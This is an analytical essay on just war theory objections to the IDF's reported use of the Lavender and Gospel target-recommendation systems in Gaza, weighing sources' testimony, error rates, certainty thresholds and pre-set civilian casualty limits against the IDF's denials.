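# Just war criticisms of AI target-recommendation systems: Lavender, the Gospel and the war in Gaza

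## What the systems are reported to do, and the principles used to judge them

Lavender and the Gospel are software tools that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) uses to sort intelligence about people and buildings in the Gaza Strip. The war in Gaza began on October 7, 2023, when militants led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed around 1,200 people and abducted some 240. Gaza's health authorities put the Palestinian dead at more than 73,000 by September 2026 (Balmer, *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, 2026). Since November 2023, journalists citing Israeli intelligence personnel have reported that the tools recommended people and buildings for attack far faster than analysts could, and that the people who approved the strikes often did very little checking. The IDF rejects that description. The tools' use has drawn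 criticism from within just war theory, the moral theory of when and how people may fight wars. Only how wars are fought is at issue here, since one can object to a way of choosing targets regardless of one's view of the war.

Lavender and the Gospel are decision-support systems, which analyze data and recommend an action, in this case a target, for a human to accept or reject. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean-affairs institute in Barcelona, puts the IDF's targeting tools in this class. Such software may clean raw sensor data, search it for leads, fill in the details of a target or help plan the strike. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and engages a target from its own sensor readings, with no person deciding on that target. Human Rights Watch (2024) has long campaigned for a treaty ban on autonomous weapons, yet it concludes that the Israeli tools are not among them, because a person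 decides separately whether to attack what the software recommends. Critics therefore have to argue that this person contributed too little to the decision, which is harder to test than a claim that a machine killed on its own.

### From surveillance data to a strike

Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, is the most detailed public description of the chain. In earlier wars, intelligence officers told Abraham, a "human target" meant a senior commander whom the IDF's lawyers would allow it to kill at home, even with civilians around. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's armed wing, find his address and phone number, and learn when he was home. That was feasible for a few dozen names. After October 7, the officers said, the IDF decided to treat every operative (a member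 of the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group) as a human target, regardless of rank. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior operatives and did not know who they were.

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender draws on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Its developers trained it on data about known operatives to identify the characteristics those operatives share and look for them in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit, describes a "target machine" of this kind without naming Lavender. The book's list of characteristics includes sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often.

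Human Rights Watch identifies the method as probably positive-unlabeled learning, based on a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200. It believes the officer was describing either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The method trains a classifier on confirmed militants and a group of unlabeled people, an unknown fraction of whom are also militants, whereas ordinary classification also uses confirmed non-militants. Human Rights Watch objects that applying such a method to a whole population relies heavily on guesswork.

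Suppose a man in Gaza City receives a rating above the threshold officers have set for potential targets. A person then checks the recommendation, which took about 20 seconds for suspected junior operatives, according to one of Abraham's sources. The man's name then goes into tracking software. The IDF's surveillance systems can link nearly every resident to a family house, and programs such as Where's Daddy? follow thousands of people at once and alert a targeting officer when one of them comes home. The officer then marks the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF uses a tool with this function but did not confirm further technical details. The sources said the IDF struck homes because a private house was the easiest place to find someone. But a strike prompted by a man's return home is also likely to come when his family is there, often at night.

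Before a strike, someone estimates how many civilians it will kill. Five sources told +972 that this estimate appears in the target's file, and officers compared it with the casualty limit that applied to that class of target at the time. Three of Abraham's sources said that the IDF used only unguided bombs on junior operatives marked by Lavender, to save expensive ones, which usually collapsed the house on everyone inside. The IDF told the Guardian that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided and that trained pilots can release unguided bombs with high precision. According to the sources, the bomb fell on several occasions when the target was not at home, because no one had verified his presence in real time.

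Defenders of the IDF cite the casualty estimate in its favor. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* (2026) notes that Abraham's own sources described bombing as conditional on the estimate, and argues that calculating civilian harm is not evidence of targeting civilians. That seems right, since an attacker who made no estimate could not respect any limit on civilian harm. The level of the limits and the accuracy of the estimates remain in dispute.

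The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) does for buildings what Lavender does for people. It is also the older story: +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023) described it in November 2023, about four months before Lavender became public. According to the intelligence sources in that article, the Gospel processes more data than tens of thousands of officers could and recommends sites to bomb, among them the private homes of suspected operatives. The article sorts the targets that Israeli aircraft struck into four groups:

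- ordinary military targets, such as rocket launchers and armed cells
- tunnels
- operatives' homes
- "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings whose destruction, the sources said, was supposed to turn civilians against Hamas

Human Rights Watch attributes all four to the Gospel. The +972 article is more cautious, and ties the software specifically to the homes.

### How many targets

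On November 2, 2023, the IDF spokesperson said that the Gospel made it possible "to produce targets at a fast pace". Earlier that year Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had told the Israeli outlet Ynet about a new targeting division that combined hundreds of soldiers with AI. Kochavi said the division generated 100 new targets a day during the eleven-day operation of May 2021, whereas the IDF had at times created 50 a year in Gaza. +972 Magazine quotes both statements alongside the IDF's strike counts. The IDF attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or roughly 430 a day. In the 51-day war of 2014 it struck between 5,266 and 6,231, at most 122 a day. Sources who had served in 2014 and 2021 said that after a few weeks, or even ten days, of 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force had no targets of military value left.

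Kochavi compared years when the IDF produced few targets with a wartime peak, and he credited a large new staff as well as its software. The count of 15,000 covers everything the IDF struck, including targets that analysts had on file before the war, and nobody outside the military knows how many began as software recommendations. The claim that software kept the bombing going has some support outside +972. An NZ Herald article cites two people familiar with the operation, who said that the prewar bank of targets ran low and that the IDF turned to the Gospel to refill it.

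Four of Abraham's sources said that Lavender had marked 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One of them called this the peak and said that the total changed with the definition of an operative and the threshold in use. The figure does not directly measure how many of those people the IDF attacked. The IDF denies that any such kill list exists.

### The military's account

In a statement published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes the same tools as aids to research. It says that Lavender is a general-purpose database that organizes information from several existing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, and that a person's presence in it is never enough to justify an attack. According to the statement, the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to look at more closely. The analyst must then independently examine the basis for the suggestion,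 and an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander, who is neither an analyst nor an intelligence officer, decides whether to strike after weighing legal and humanitarian considerations. Each strike requires its own assessment of military advantage and civilian harm. The IDF says that the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error, and so reduce unintended harm to civilians.

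*Israel's Targeting AI*, from the London defense institute RUSI, reports that the IDF's stated goal is a "complete match" between the Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's before any strike. A match could come from independent agreement or from an analyst who simply goes along with the software, so the goal alone does not show that the analyst's judgment is independent. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* (2026) reports that air force operations staff and military lawyers take part in targeting decisions, and that pilots sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared.

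The IDF's response contradicts the critics less than the tone on either side suggests. Its most repeated denial, which Ben Kimon quotes in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026), is that AI has never independently selected targets. Abraham's sources also said that a human approved each target, but they said this person had almost nothing to do. The IDF's statements mostly concern what its directives require, while the sources describe what officers did in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be accurate if officers departed from the directives, or if commanders let them. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

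The two accounts conflict over whether the IDF uses AI to identify suspected terrorists. The IDF told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". Yet the Unit 8200 officer's lecture described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the IDF had first used in Gaza in 2021. Abraham obtained footage of the lecture, in which the officer explains that the unit ranks the results and sets a threshold. The public record supports the critics, at least on whether the IDF has built such a tool. It does not show how officers used Lavender in 2023, and the same officer insisted that people "of flesh and blood" make the decisions.

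### What anonymous testimony can establish

Almost everything known about what happens inside the targeting rooms comes from anonymous sources. The November 2023 article draws on testimony from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, along with Palestinian testimony and official statements. The April 2024 article draws on testimony from six intelligence officers, all of whom served during the war and had worked directly with the AI tools. In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. It draws on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, explain that they published some of the film's testimony earlier, in the investigative reports, so the three groups probably overlap and include fewer than 37 people in total.

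The IDF replied to the film that no one can verify who the speakers are or whether they served at all. In a longer rebuttal, summarized in i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026), it argued that intelligence staff see only the early stages of the process, so one of them might remember a preliminary estimate of the civilians near a target and never learn of the precautions that others added later. The IDF also complained that the film cites no directives and gives no dates, places or casualty figures for the strikes it describes. The filmmakers had declined to supply a copy, so the IDF was relying on the account of a representative who had attended a screening. The Guardian, which produced the film, answers that some interviewees took part in several stages, including final approval, and that it checked their testimony against leaked classified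 documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources. i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026) reports that exchange.

Testimony like this is decent evidence that a practice existed where the witnesses worked. Several of them describe the same steps, many incriminate themselves in doing so, and parts of their account (the ratings, the threshold, the pace) match what Israeli officers had said in public. But it is poor evidence of how common the practice was, because two dozen people who agreed to talk are not a representative sample of the targeting staff. They cannot say what share of strikes followed the pattern they describe or how often someone further along the chain stopped one. Lavender's reported error rate of roughly 10 percent has the same weakness, since the public knows of it only through the sources'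 account of an internal check.

The IDF holds records that could answer much of this. According to i24NEWS, the IDF has not yet released figures for the civilians and combatants killed in the strikes at issue, or said how often officers overrode the tools' recommendations. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the IDF used each tool, or how far officers combined it with other intelligence. Without access to Lavender, it also could not establish which data raise a person's rating. The moral criticisms therefore have to be conditional on officers having worked as the sources say.

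### Whom soldiers may attack

Critics and defenders argue from the same principles. Discrimination allows soldiers to attack only combatants and military objects. Proportionality requires that the civilian harm attackers expect not be excessive relative to the military advantage they expect. It applies even when the target is a combatant, since a bomb aimed at a fighter may also kill the fighter's children. In the chain described above, discrimination bears on the rating and the human check, and proportionality on the casualty estimate. Discrimination rests on the idea of liability. People are liable to attack when they have lost the right not to be attacked, through their conduct or role. Philosophers disagree about whether conduct or role is what matters.

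Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) set the terms of the modern debate, holds that a person's role determines whether they may be attacked. Soldiers on both sides lose their immunity because they have become dangerous to other people, regardless of which side is in the right. Walzer calls this the moral equality of soldiers. Soldiers may be attacked even when they are doing nothing threatening. Walzer discusses riflemen who catch an enemy bathing or enjoying the sunrise and cannot bring themselves to fire, and concludes that they would have been entitled to. Civilians keep their immunity unless they make what soldiers need in order to fight. Workers in a tank factory may be attacked while they are at work there, but workers who make the army's food may not.

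Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that a person becomes liable to attack by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, one that wrongs the people it endangers. Posing a threat is not enough. A guard who draws a gun in defense threatens the bank robber, but this does not give the robber a right to shoot the guard. On this view, soldiers who fight for a just cause by permissible means keep their right not to be attacked, and enemies who kill them do wrong. Coercion or honest error can reduce a person's responsibility. Some civilians could in principle be liable too, though McMahan thinks this seldom justifies attacking them and wants the law to keep protecting all civilians.

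The law of armed conflict, the treaties and customary rules that bind the parties to a war, has its own versions of discrimination (which lawyers call distinction) and proportionality. Its rule on who may be targeted is much closer to Walzer's view, since membership in an organized armed group is enough to make someone a lawful target, whichever side is in the right. The moral principles are a separate standard for judging the law itself, so a killing that the law permits may still be wrong.

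Walzer and McMahan agree about many of the people in Abraham's report. A civil defense worker whom Lavender marks because of a phone pattern has no combat role and bears no responsibility for an unjust threat. The two disagree about actual operatives. For Walzer, a junior member of the armed wing, asleep at home, is a combatant like any other. McMahan would have to ask what the man has done or is likely to do, whether he joined freely, and whether the people he threatens are fighting justly. Someone who took part in the October 7 killings is plainly liable. A man who joined under pressure and has only carried supplies is a harder case, and so is a man who has fought only Israeli soldiers, if their campaign was unjust.

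A rating of the kind Abraham's sources describe could not settle McMahan's questions. A high score is at best evidence of membership, which Walzer's account requires, and membership is only partial evidence of responsibility. McMahan accepts that soldiers have never been able to investigate each enemy's conscience, and he allows soldiers in a just war to presume that the combatants they face are liable. That presumption looks reasonable for members of an organization that planned and carried out the October 7 attack, but it depends on the person being a member. When software has matched a man at home to a pattern, the attacker does not know for certain that he is one.

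## Killing on a probability that someone is a combatant

Soldiers can seldom be certain who is a combatant, and they kill some civilians by mistake. The principle of discrimination cannot require certainty, because then nobody could fight. A critic of Lavender therefore has to say how sure an attacker must be and show that the officers using it were less sure than that. The main public evidence about how sure they were is the system's reported error rate of roughly 10 percent.

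### Where the 10 percent figure comes from

Abraham's sources said the IDF at first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked, and judged about 90 percent of the marks correct. The IDF then let officers adopt Lavender's recommendations wholesale. Officers were supposed to treat a mark more or less as an order, and did not have to look at the raw intelligence behind it.

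What the staff counted as correct matters more than the size of their sample. If they checked 300 people, chance alone would probably throw the result off by no more than three or four percentage points. Abraham describes the check in one passage as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but in another he describes the 10 percent as people who did not belong to the armed wing at all. These tests differ because Hamas also ran Gaza's government and employed police officers and civil defense workers. If the checkers accepted any tie to Hamas, their count of correct identifications included some people whom the principle of discrimination protects, and the true error rate was higher than 10 percent.

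The sources found it unclear who counted as a Hamas operative. One asked whether the term covers a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or one who used to belong but has left. Another, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. His larger worry was that a system trained on these civilians' communication habits would mark other civilians who resembled them. Consistent with this worry, the sources said Lavender had wrongly marked police and civil defense workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a name and nickname with an operative.

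Such a check might miss another kind of mistake. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when an operative had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The operative's rating could then be correct even though the bomb hit someone else's house.

The check also measured the error rate at only one point in time. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold because their superiors were shouting at them for more. At times the IDF defined an operative so broadly that the system began to flag civil defense workers and police. The public does not know whether anyone measured the error rate again after each change.

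### What a looser threshold does

An example with invented numbers, none of which describe Lavender, shows why the threshold matters so much. Suppose a population contains 500,000 men, of whom 30,000 are operatives. At a strict setting, a system identifies 90 percent of the operatives and wrongly marks 1 percent of the other men. At a loose setting, it identifies 95 percent of the operatives and wrongly marks 5 percent of the other men.

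| | Strict setting | Loose setting | Added by loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operatives marked | 27,000 | 28,500 | 1,500 |
| Other men marked | 4,700 | 23,500 | 18,800 |
| Total marked | 31,700 | 52,000 | 20,300 |
| Error rate | 15% | 45% | 93% |

Operatives make up just 6 percent of this population, so even a system that wrongly marks only 1 in 100 of the other men marks a large number of them. Lowering the threshold for marking someone then adds a great many more of these men but few operatives, because the system had already found most of the operatives.

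The last column is the relevant one for an officer who lowers the threshold on a slow day. That officer is deciding whether to attack the additional 20,300 men, almost none of whom are operatives, even though most of the men on the full list are. An average over the list therefore cannot justify attacking a man near the bottom of it.

A rating of 90 also does not necessarily mean a 90 percent chance that someone is an operative. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, the legal researcher Woodcock and the computer scientist Rehak explain the score as a measure of statistical similarity to confirmed militants. To turn similarity into a probability, the developers would need to estimate how common operatives are in the population, and that estimate changes whenever the definition of an operative changes.

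### How sure an attacker must be

One way to set a standard is to weigh the two ways an attack can turn out. Let *p* be the probability that the target is an operative, *B* the value of stopping him, and *C* the badness of wrongly killing a civilian. Leave aside anyone else in the house. The expected good of attacking exceeds the expected harm only if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

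If wrongly killing a civilian is nineteen times as bad as stopping an operative is good, the attacker must be more than 95 percent sure that the target is an operative. Someone who attacks when only 90 percent sure is treating a wrongful killing as at most nine times as bad as stopping an operative is good. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Under the same formula, that ratio gives a threshold of about 91 percent.

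Killing a junior operative requires more certainty than killing a commander, because less is lost by letting the junior operative go. If *C* is still nineteen times the value of stopping a junior operative, and stopping a commander is worth ten times as much as stopping a junior operative, the threshold for the commander is 19/29, or about 66 percent.

Officers reportedly spent their time checking senior commanders rather than junior militants. One of Abraham's sources defended this by saying that only senior commanders were worth an officer's time, and that with a junior militant one accepts the margin of error. Analysts' time was scarce, but if officers would otherwise attack, a reliable check prevents the same expected harm, (1 − *p*)*C*, whether the man is a commander or a private. The check causes some delay, which matters less when the target is unimportant. With too few analysts to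 check everyone, the source's position works only if a wrongful killing is less than nine times as bad as stopping a junior operative is good, assuming the 90 percent figure is right. Another source was surprised at orders to bomb a house to kill such an unimportant soldier, and called these "garbage targets".

A defender of the IDF can reply that *B* is larger than this suggests, because junior operatives made up most of the force that Israeli troops were about to face on the ground, and a man at home tonight may be firing at them next week. That seems a fair point about actual fighters, but it does not apply to the police officers and civil defense workers, who in B.'s own judgment did not really endanger soldiers.

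### Why some philosophers reject the weighing

When the target is valuable enough, the formula allows an officer to deliberately kill a man who is probably a civilian. If killing a certain commander would do four times as much good as a wrongful killing does harm, for example, the threshold falls to 20 percent. Haque (2012) raises this objection in *Killing in the Fog of War* against what he calls the Balancing Approach, which he finds among leading states, scholars and practitioners. He argues that it ignores the moral differences between killing and letting die and between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally.

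Haque argues instead that a soldier may never intentionally kill someone without a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant, however much good the killing would do. Above that minimum, the required certainty varies with the harm a mistake would cause, weighted to reflect that killing is worse than letting die, and soldiers who cannot reach it must hold their fire. For targeted killings of people who pose no immediate threat, Haque requires conclusive reason to believe that they are combatants, except in rare cases.

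A man asleep at home poses no immediate threat, and a high rating is not conclusive reason to believe anything about him if nobody has examined the evidence behind it. Haque wrote the strict rule for operations against selected individuals. Tracking a named man to his house and bombing it when he arrives looks like targeted killing, however long the list of targets, so the rule arguably applies even though the IDF was fighting a whole armed force.

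Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, replies to Haque with a lower standard, preponderance of the evidence, which requires only that the target is more likely than not a combatant. She thinks that tests based on soldiers' beliefs raise conceptual and practical problems. She also argues that giving extra weight above the threshold to the difference between killing and letting die counts it twice, and that the difference deserves little weight anyway when soldiers owe special duties to one another. Of the standards considered here, hers is the most favorable to the IDF. A 10 percent error rate would easily satisfy it, and so would the loose setting in the invented example, if one judged the list as a whole. The men added by loosening the setting would fall far short of it if judged separately. It therefore matters whether officers weighed the evidence about each man or relied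 on the average.

Seth Lazar rejects any fixed probability threshold. He argues in *In dubious battle* (2018) that a standard modeled on "beyond a reasonable doubt" in criminal trials faces insurmountable obstacles. One difficulty, which Tarsney raises in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, is that any particular number seems arbitrary. Another is that the risk accumulates over many strikes. If 100 independent strikes each have a 95 percent chance of killing a combatant rather than a civilian, each satisfies a 95 percent rule, but the chance that at least one kills a civilian is more than 99 percent. It is unclear whether the rule permits the campaign as a whole.

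Lazar thinks that people who believe in rights and duties should use decision theory instead, with values that reflect how much worse it is to kill than to fail to save. This is compatible with the formula above, provided that *C* is large. But *Duty and Doubt* points out that a duty-based ethics cannot justify a choice now by the good results of choosing that way in the long run, which is a popular reason for trusting such formulas. One of Abraham's sources gave a similar justification, saying that even if you did not know that the machine was right in a particular case, "you know that statistically it's fine". In a duty-based ethics, the presence of nine operatives elsewhere on the list does not justify killing the tenth man, who had done nothing to lose his right to life.

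Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, gives an account of the wrong done to that man. In his example, a demolition worker, Allie, hears that a sniper is shooting at a crowd from the building she is about to destroy. She sees a man who seems to be aiming a rifle, checks through a telescope, and blows up the building, 99 percent sure that he is the sniper. He is in fact holding a camera with a long lens. In a second version, Allie has no telescope, sees the man only dimly, thinks it 20 percent likely that he is the sniper, and blows up the building anyway. Most people would say that the second Allie is more to blame. Lazar also argues that the second killing itself wrongs the victim more gravely, because it shows less respect for his life and leaves his safety more to luck.

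For Lazar, the relevant probability is the one the killer sincerely holds. On this view, an officer who honestly relied on the 90 percent figure would have wronged a civilian less seriously than one who knew that the threshold had dropped that morning. Knowing the error rate does not excuse either officer.

### The duty to verify

The law of armed conflict sets no percentage for how likely it must be that a person is a combatant. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and to presume in case of doubt that a person is a civilian. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, oppose reading these rules as a single threshold at which an attacker is "certain enough", partly because militaries do not choose targets that way. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* argues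 that the minimum certainty the law requires varies with conditions on the ground. Haque's objection to balancing applies to a flexible standard like this unless it also has a fixed minimum.

Michael Schmitt, a prominent American scholar of this body of law, has also analyzed the Israeli tools. He holds that software that recommends targets is not unlawful in itself, and that the lawfulness of an attack depends on how officers verify and use the output. He is right to focus on this, because a good check can greatly reduce the error rate. Suppose a system marks 1,000 people as operatives and 100 of them are not. If an analyst looks at each case independently and catches 80 of the mistakes without rejecting any real operatives, 20 mistakes remain among 920 targets, and the error rate falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent.

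The sources said that the only check on suspected junior operatives was whether the target was male. This catches women marked by mistake, since the armed wings have no women, but it leaves every wrongly marked man on the list. If analysts also verified each target independently, as the IDF says they must, Lavender's error rate is a poor guide to how many of the people attacked were misidentified. If they did not, the IDF would have to show that further checks were not feasible. One source argued that there is no time in war to build a case against every target. That argument is persuasive when someone is about to shoot, but less so for men whom the IDF was waiting to find at home, especially if, as B. said, much of the hurry came from a demand for more targets.

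### Evidence of association

Some critics think that the data are of the wrong kind, so more checking would not satisfy them. In *The Algorithmically Accelerated Killing Machine* (2024), an essay for the Society for Social Studies of Science, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argues that militaries treat surveillance data as plain signs of what is out there, even though people have engineered a long chain of steps between a phone signal and a category like "person of interest". Outsiders do not know how the IDF validates the data or what assumptions go into the categories. Suchman is writing about the Gospel, but her objection is, if anything, more serious for a system that rates people.

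Woodcock describes Lavender's score as the probability that a person belongs to a militant group or is close to one. On both Walzer's view and McMahan's, being close to a militant group does not make someone liable to attack. An operative's brother is close to a militant group, and so is a neighbor who lends the operative a phone. Woodcock and Rehak conclude that using such software leads to systematic violations of the law.

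The type of data alone does not support that conclusion. Nearly all evidence of membership in a secret organization is indirect, and contacts and movements can be good evidence of a person's role. Human analysts have long reasoned this way. In Pakistan, the United States carried out "signature strikes" on men whose names it did not know, because their behavior fit a pattern. Those strikes drew the same objection, so the precedent does not show that the method is acceptable. An analyst who infers membership can at least be asked for reasons, but Abraham's sources said that officers did not have to find out why Lavender had marked someone.

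It is not known whether Lavender counted frequent changes of phone and address, two of the signs in the Unit 8200 commander's book. If it did, these signs would have become much less useful once the bombing began, because most of Gaza's population was fleeing from place to place. One of Abraham's sources said that in war Palestinians change phones all the time, give them to a friend or a wife, or lose them. A check on data from before the displacement would not have revealed this problem. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) likewise faults the Israeli tools for relying on "faulty data and inexact approximations".

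### Scoring people and losing restraint

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz raise a different objection, which would apply even if the ratings were accurate. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), they argue that some of history's worst killing was methodical. They are responding to defenders of autonomous weapons, who often say that machines will respect the rules better than soldiers because they kill without anger or panic. Renic and Schwarz argue that when killing becomes systematic, people come to value the targets less, and those who do the killing lose some of their capacity to judge it for themselves. An officer who sees a score lacks the reason to hesitate that Walzer's riflemen had when they saw a man bathing and held their fire.

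The paper is about autonomous weapons. Wood, Robbins and colleagues warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that criticisms of one kind of military system do not always transfer to another, but some of the testimony suggests that this criticism does. An officer told Abraham that one day he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. He said this made sense at the time and seemed a serious decision only in retrospect. Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024) reports a similar worry about "routinization" among officers who work with such systems.

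B. gave the best reply to Renic and Schwarz, but also some evidence for their view. Everyone in the unit had lost people on October 7, and B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is an advantage, since grief and anger also lead soldiers to kill civilians. But anger could still affect the decisions that people made, such as where to set the threshold. B. also said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier. Making it easier to kill fighters may be no loss, but it also became easier to kill everyone else on the list.

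### The error rate of the alternative

Defenders of targeting software often point out that human analysts make mistakes too. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that militaries use AI to sort raw data partly to avoid errors from fatigue. If tired analysts would have misidentified 20 percent of the same people, a critic who cares about wrongful killing should prefer a system that misidentifies 10 percent. The IDF has not published an error rate for its analysts, so outsiders cannot make the comparison.

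Analysts, however, could not have built cases against tens of thousands of junior operatives, so they would not have selected the same people. In another invented example, analysts select 500 targets with an error rate of 20 percent, and software selects 30,000 with an error rate of 10 percent. If the military attacks everyone selected, the analysts' list leads to 100 wrongful killings and the software's to 3,000. The software's list also reaches 27,000 operatives instead of 400, and a defender will say that attacking operatives in such numbers is how one defeats an army.

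The realistic alternative for most of those operatives was to attack them only when they were fighting and their conduct showed that they were combatants. That would have spared some civilians but exposed Israeli soldiers to more danger. Haque would require the soldiers to accept the added risk unless it was substantially greater than the reduction in risk to civilians. Ferzan, who gives weight to what soldiers owe one another, would probably require them to accept less risk.

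## Civilian deaths permitted in advance

An attack on a correctly identified operative is still wrong if it kills too many other people. According to Israeli soldiers and officers, commanders set casualty limits for classes of strikes before anyone had chosen a target, and officers could approve any strike expected to kill no more civilians than the limit for its class. The IDF denies that such limits ever authorized strikes automatically.

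### The reported limits

In November 2023, an intelligence source told +972 Magazine that when the general directive is "Collateral Damage 5", officers may strike every target whose file predicts five or fewer civilian deaths. A security official who had served in earlier operations recalled a stricter practice, in which a house marked Collateral Damage 5 was approved only if a senior commander was known to live there.

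Abraham's sources gave higher numbers for the first weeks of the war. One said that officers could kill up to 20 civilians along with each suspected junior operative, and another said 15. According to the sources, the limit applied regardless of the man's rank, importance or age, and nobody weighed the individual case. B., the senior officer, recalled that the limit started at 15, dropped to five after a week and then rose again. The numbers were far larger for senior commanders. B. said the officers knew that a strike on the commander of Hamas's Shuja'iya Battalion would kill more than 100 civilians. Another source said that the IDF authorized about 300 deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander whose location it knew only imprecisely. Commanders accepted these numbers in advance, and the actual death tolls can differ. A resident recalled that people pulled around 50 bodies from the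 rubble on the first day after the Nofal strike.

The New York Times reached similar conclusions with a larger group of sources. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials and on dozens of military records. At 1 p.m. on October 7, the military leadership gave mid-ranking officers the authority to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. IDF protocols have four risk levels, which allow zero, five, ten and 20 civilian deaths, and the order made the highest level standard. In earlier Gaza conflicts, officers could sometimes risk five civilians, and only rarely ten or more.

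The rules later tightened. From November 5, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. By late January they needed it for nearly all strikes that endangered that many civilians, except those on the most senior commanders. Abraham's sources disagree about how long the permissive phase lasted. E. said the mass bombing of junior operatives stopped after a week or two, while A. said the high limit applied for most of his service.

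The United States was much stricter in its war against the Islamic State. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that war, said that the limit on expected civilian deaths was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. In *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, Lattimer (2023) inferred from a strike on Jabalia, in northern Gaza, that Israel tolerated several times as many civilian deaths as the United States had. The IDF told the Times that this war was "hardly comparable" to others, given the scale of the October 7 attack, the tunnels and the militants' efforts to hide among civilians.

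### What the IDF denies

The IDF says that it assesses each strike individually. Ben Kimon reports that in October 2026 it stated that its binding directives had never automatically authorized a fixed number of deaths, "such as 20 in a strike against a junior operative". It also said that it had never approved a strike expected to kill anything close to 500 civilians.

Neither denial contradicts the Times. It does report a figure of 500, but as a daily cap on the number of civilians all strikes together could endanger. The October 7 order it describes authorized officers to risk 20 lives, which is compatible with a duty to judge each strike. The IDF also acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed. The IDF's disagreement is with Abraham's sources, over whether officers still weighed strikes that fell below the limit.

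### Why a limit cannot replace judgment

An officer has to judge the proportionality of each strike, but a casualty limit covers a whole class of targets, some much more important than others. Suppose one junior operative fires anti-tank missiles and will face Israeli troops within days, while another guards a storeroom. If 20 civilian deaths are barely proportionate for killing the first man, they are excessive for killing the second. The limit could guarantee proportionality by itself only if commanders set it low enough for the least important man in the class.

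A limit also does not account for alternatives. If a target is at home with four relatives tonight but will probably be alone tomorrow, the officer has a strong reason to wait, though a limit of 20 does not require it.

Defenders can reply that the permitted number of civilian deaths is only a ceiling, as it was under Gersten's rule, which sent more dangerous strikes to a more senior commander. Officers still have to judge each case below the ceiling, so the rule restrains a hasty or angry officer without authorizing any strike. This is a sensible way to run an air force, and the IDF seems to have used its limits this way in earlier operations, when a strike on a house marked Collateral Damage 5 could still be refused. B.'s complaint that a limit of five "made it really difficult for us to attack" also suggests that officers obeyed the limit.

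But B. also said that once he had checked that a marked person was male, bombing was permitted, subject to the examination of collateral damage. If that examination meant only checking whether the estimate was below the limit, the limit had replaced the proportionality judgment. With a ceiling of 20, few strikes on family homes would have been referred to a senior commander. Airwars, a London-based group that monitors civilian harm, found that when civilians died alongside relatives in October 2023, at least 15 members of the family died on average.

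Defenders of the IDF object that critics present a safeguard as wrongdoing. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, points out that Western militaries routinely estimate collateral damage and that the law requires them to. Zlochin cites Sarit Zehavi, a reserve lieutenant colonel who helped develop the IDF's process, as saying that its purpose was to reduce casualties by changing the weapon, warning residents or cancelling the strike. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert whom The Jerusalem Post quotes, says software can help with such choices. In his example, a bomb that hits one side of a building may catch the house next door in the blast, while a bomb from another direction may send the blast towards open ground.

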